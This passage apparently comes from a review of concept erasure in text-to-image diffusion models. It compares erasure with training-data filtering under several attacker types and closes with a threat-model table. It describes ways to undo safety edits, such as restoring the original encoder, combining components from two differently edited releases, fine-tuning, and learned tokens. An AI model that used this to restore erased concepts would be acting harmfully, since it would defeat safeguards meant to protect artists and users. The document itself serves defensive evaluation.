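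### When the unedited model is public, and when it never was

Yuan and colleagues justify assuming that attackers have the weights by noting that companies publish them, citing Stable Diffusion 1.4. This example weakens their case because Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the unedited model, so an attacker has nothing to restore. Nearly every experiment on fine-tuning has the same problem. These experiments show how much an edit removed, but few of them describe something an attacker would bother to do.

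If the original model is public, erasure can't keep the concept from anyone who wants it, but it can still change what people get from the edited copy. A school or a children's book publisher might choose a version without explicit content. Its staff aren't trying to defeat the edit, so it doesn't matter to them that the original is available elsewhere. They need an edit that survives ordinary use, including fine-tuning on their own pictures, so the results for harmless fine-tuning are more relevant to them than those for learned tokens.

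If the publisher has never released the original model, an attacker has to work from the edited version, and the effort of recovery becomes a real barrier. Erasure in the text encoder is still weak if the original encoder came from a public source, because putting that encoder back undoes the erasure. A private model can also leak through several releases. If a publisher releases one version with Van Gogh's style erased in the text encoder and another with teapots erased in the denoiser, an attacker can combine the first version's denoiser with the second's encoder to get the unedited model. A private original may not stay private even without such an obvious mistake, since Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen on recovering the weights a generative model had before fine-tuning.

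A publisher who hasn't trained the model yet can instead filter the concept out of the training data, so that no unedited version ever exists. The denoiser then never learns to respond to embeddings for the concept, and nobody can regain access to the concept by putting back an old encoder. Limited evidence suggests that learned tokens also work less well on models that never saw the concept.

Pham and colleagues mention two drawbacks of filtering the training data. First, filters miss things. An audit of LAION-400M, a large public training set, found many offensive pictures that had got past the standard filters. Second, if someone finds a problem after training, the publisher has to retrain the model from scratch. Weng and colleagues add that retraining on filtered data often makes the model worse. If a collection has 50,000 pictures in Van Gogh's style, a filter that misses only one in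 a hundred still leaves 500 for the model to train on.

Filtering the data doesn't stop someone from teaching the model the concept afterwards, either. Personalisation methods exist to add objects a model has never seen, and the argument by Li and colleagues about learning from a few examples applies to filtered and erased models alike. The two defences differ in how much the attacker has to teach. A fair comparison would measure how many pictures and how much training it takes to get recognisable tench from an erased model and from one trained without tench. If both need the same amount, erasure has achieved as much as filtering. If the erased model needs seven minutes of training and the filtered one needs a day, erasure left most of the concept in the model.

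### Raising the cost or changing the default

Li and colleagues defend ResAlign partly by arguing that it makes unsafe content harder to regain. This is a serious reply to the objections in the preceding sections, because most users of an image model lack the skill to break such a defence. A defence can fail every test with full access to the weights and still prevent most misuse, if most of the people who would misuse the model won't take an extra step.

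How much imitation erasure prevents depends on what people do when the model no longer works for them. Suppose 1,000 people would use a model to imitate a living painter. If, after erasure, 900 give up, 60 install a shared bypass, and 40 move to another model, erasure has prevented 90% of the imitations. If instead 140 give up, 60 install the bypass, and 800 move to another model, it has prevented only 14%. The model and its attack success rates are the same in both cases.

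The technical difficulty of an attack doesn't predict these numbers well, because only one person has to overcome it. Once somebody has learned a token or fine-tuned the weights, everyone else can just download the file, and the original encoder is already available to download. Making an attack take seven hours instead of seven minutes hardly matters to people who download the result. The numbers depend more on how easy the file is to find, whether popular model-sharing sites remove it, and how many people know it exists.

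Encoder-side erasure is well suited to changing defaults because one edited encoder can serve many models. A website or application that offers many variants of Stable Diffusion could load the same safe encoder, such as HiRM by Lee and colleagues, into all of them. Users would then get the erased version unless they looked for the unerased one.

Neither attack success rates nor the fine-tuning results, which come from simulated users, can show whether this prevents misuse. A hosted service could test it by randomly assigning users either an erased model or an unedited one, then using the same picture classifier to count how often the concept appears in each group. It would also have to count how many users of the erased model left for another service, since they may be making the same pictures elsewhere. For open weights, useful evidence would include the number of downloads of an erased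 model, its restored versions and the unedited original, and the share of community models built on the erased version that still resist producing the concept after fine-tuning. If restored versions were rare and the original lost users after the erased version appeared, there would be a strong case for making misuse harder in this way.

The table sets each attacker against the two kinds of erasure and the other measures available.

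| Attacker | Encoder-side erasure | Denoiser-side erasure | What else can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user who types prompts | Helps | Helps, also when the prompt only implies the object | Filters on prompts and pictures |
| Adversarial prompter on a hosted service | Helps a great deal | Helps, but often less or at a cost in quality | Picture filter, limits on repeated attempts |
| Hosted user who uploads a learned token | Helps somewhat, since the token passes through the edited encoder | Varies widely between methods | Picture filter |
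| Hosted user who uploads an image prompt or a whole conditioning embedding | Does not help | Depends on which layers the edit changes | Filters on uploaded and finished pictures |
| Holder of open weights who changes only inputs | Does not help | Helps with the few methods that resist learned tokens | Filtering the training data |
| Holder who fine-tunes for a harmless purpose | AdvUnlearn's effect largely disappeared in one of two tests | Weak with ESD, much stronger with ResAlign | Filtering the training data |
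| Holder who changes weights to restore the concept | Does not help | Adds some cost at best | Filtering the training data, which also only adds cost |
| Someone who poisoned the model before erasure | Untested | Failed more than half the time on average | Weights of known origin, picture filter |
| Someone who uses another model | Does not help | Does not help | Nothing the publisher controls |
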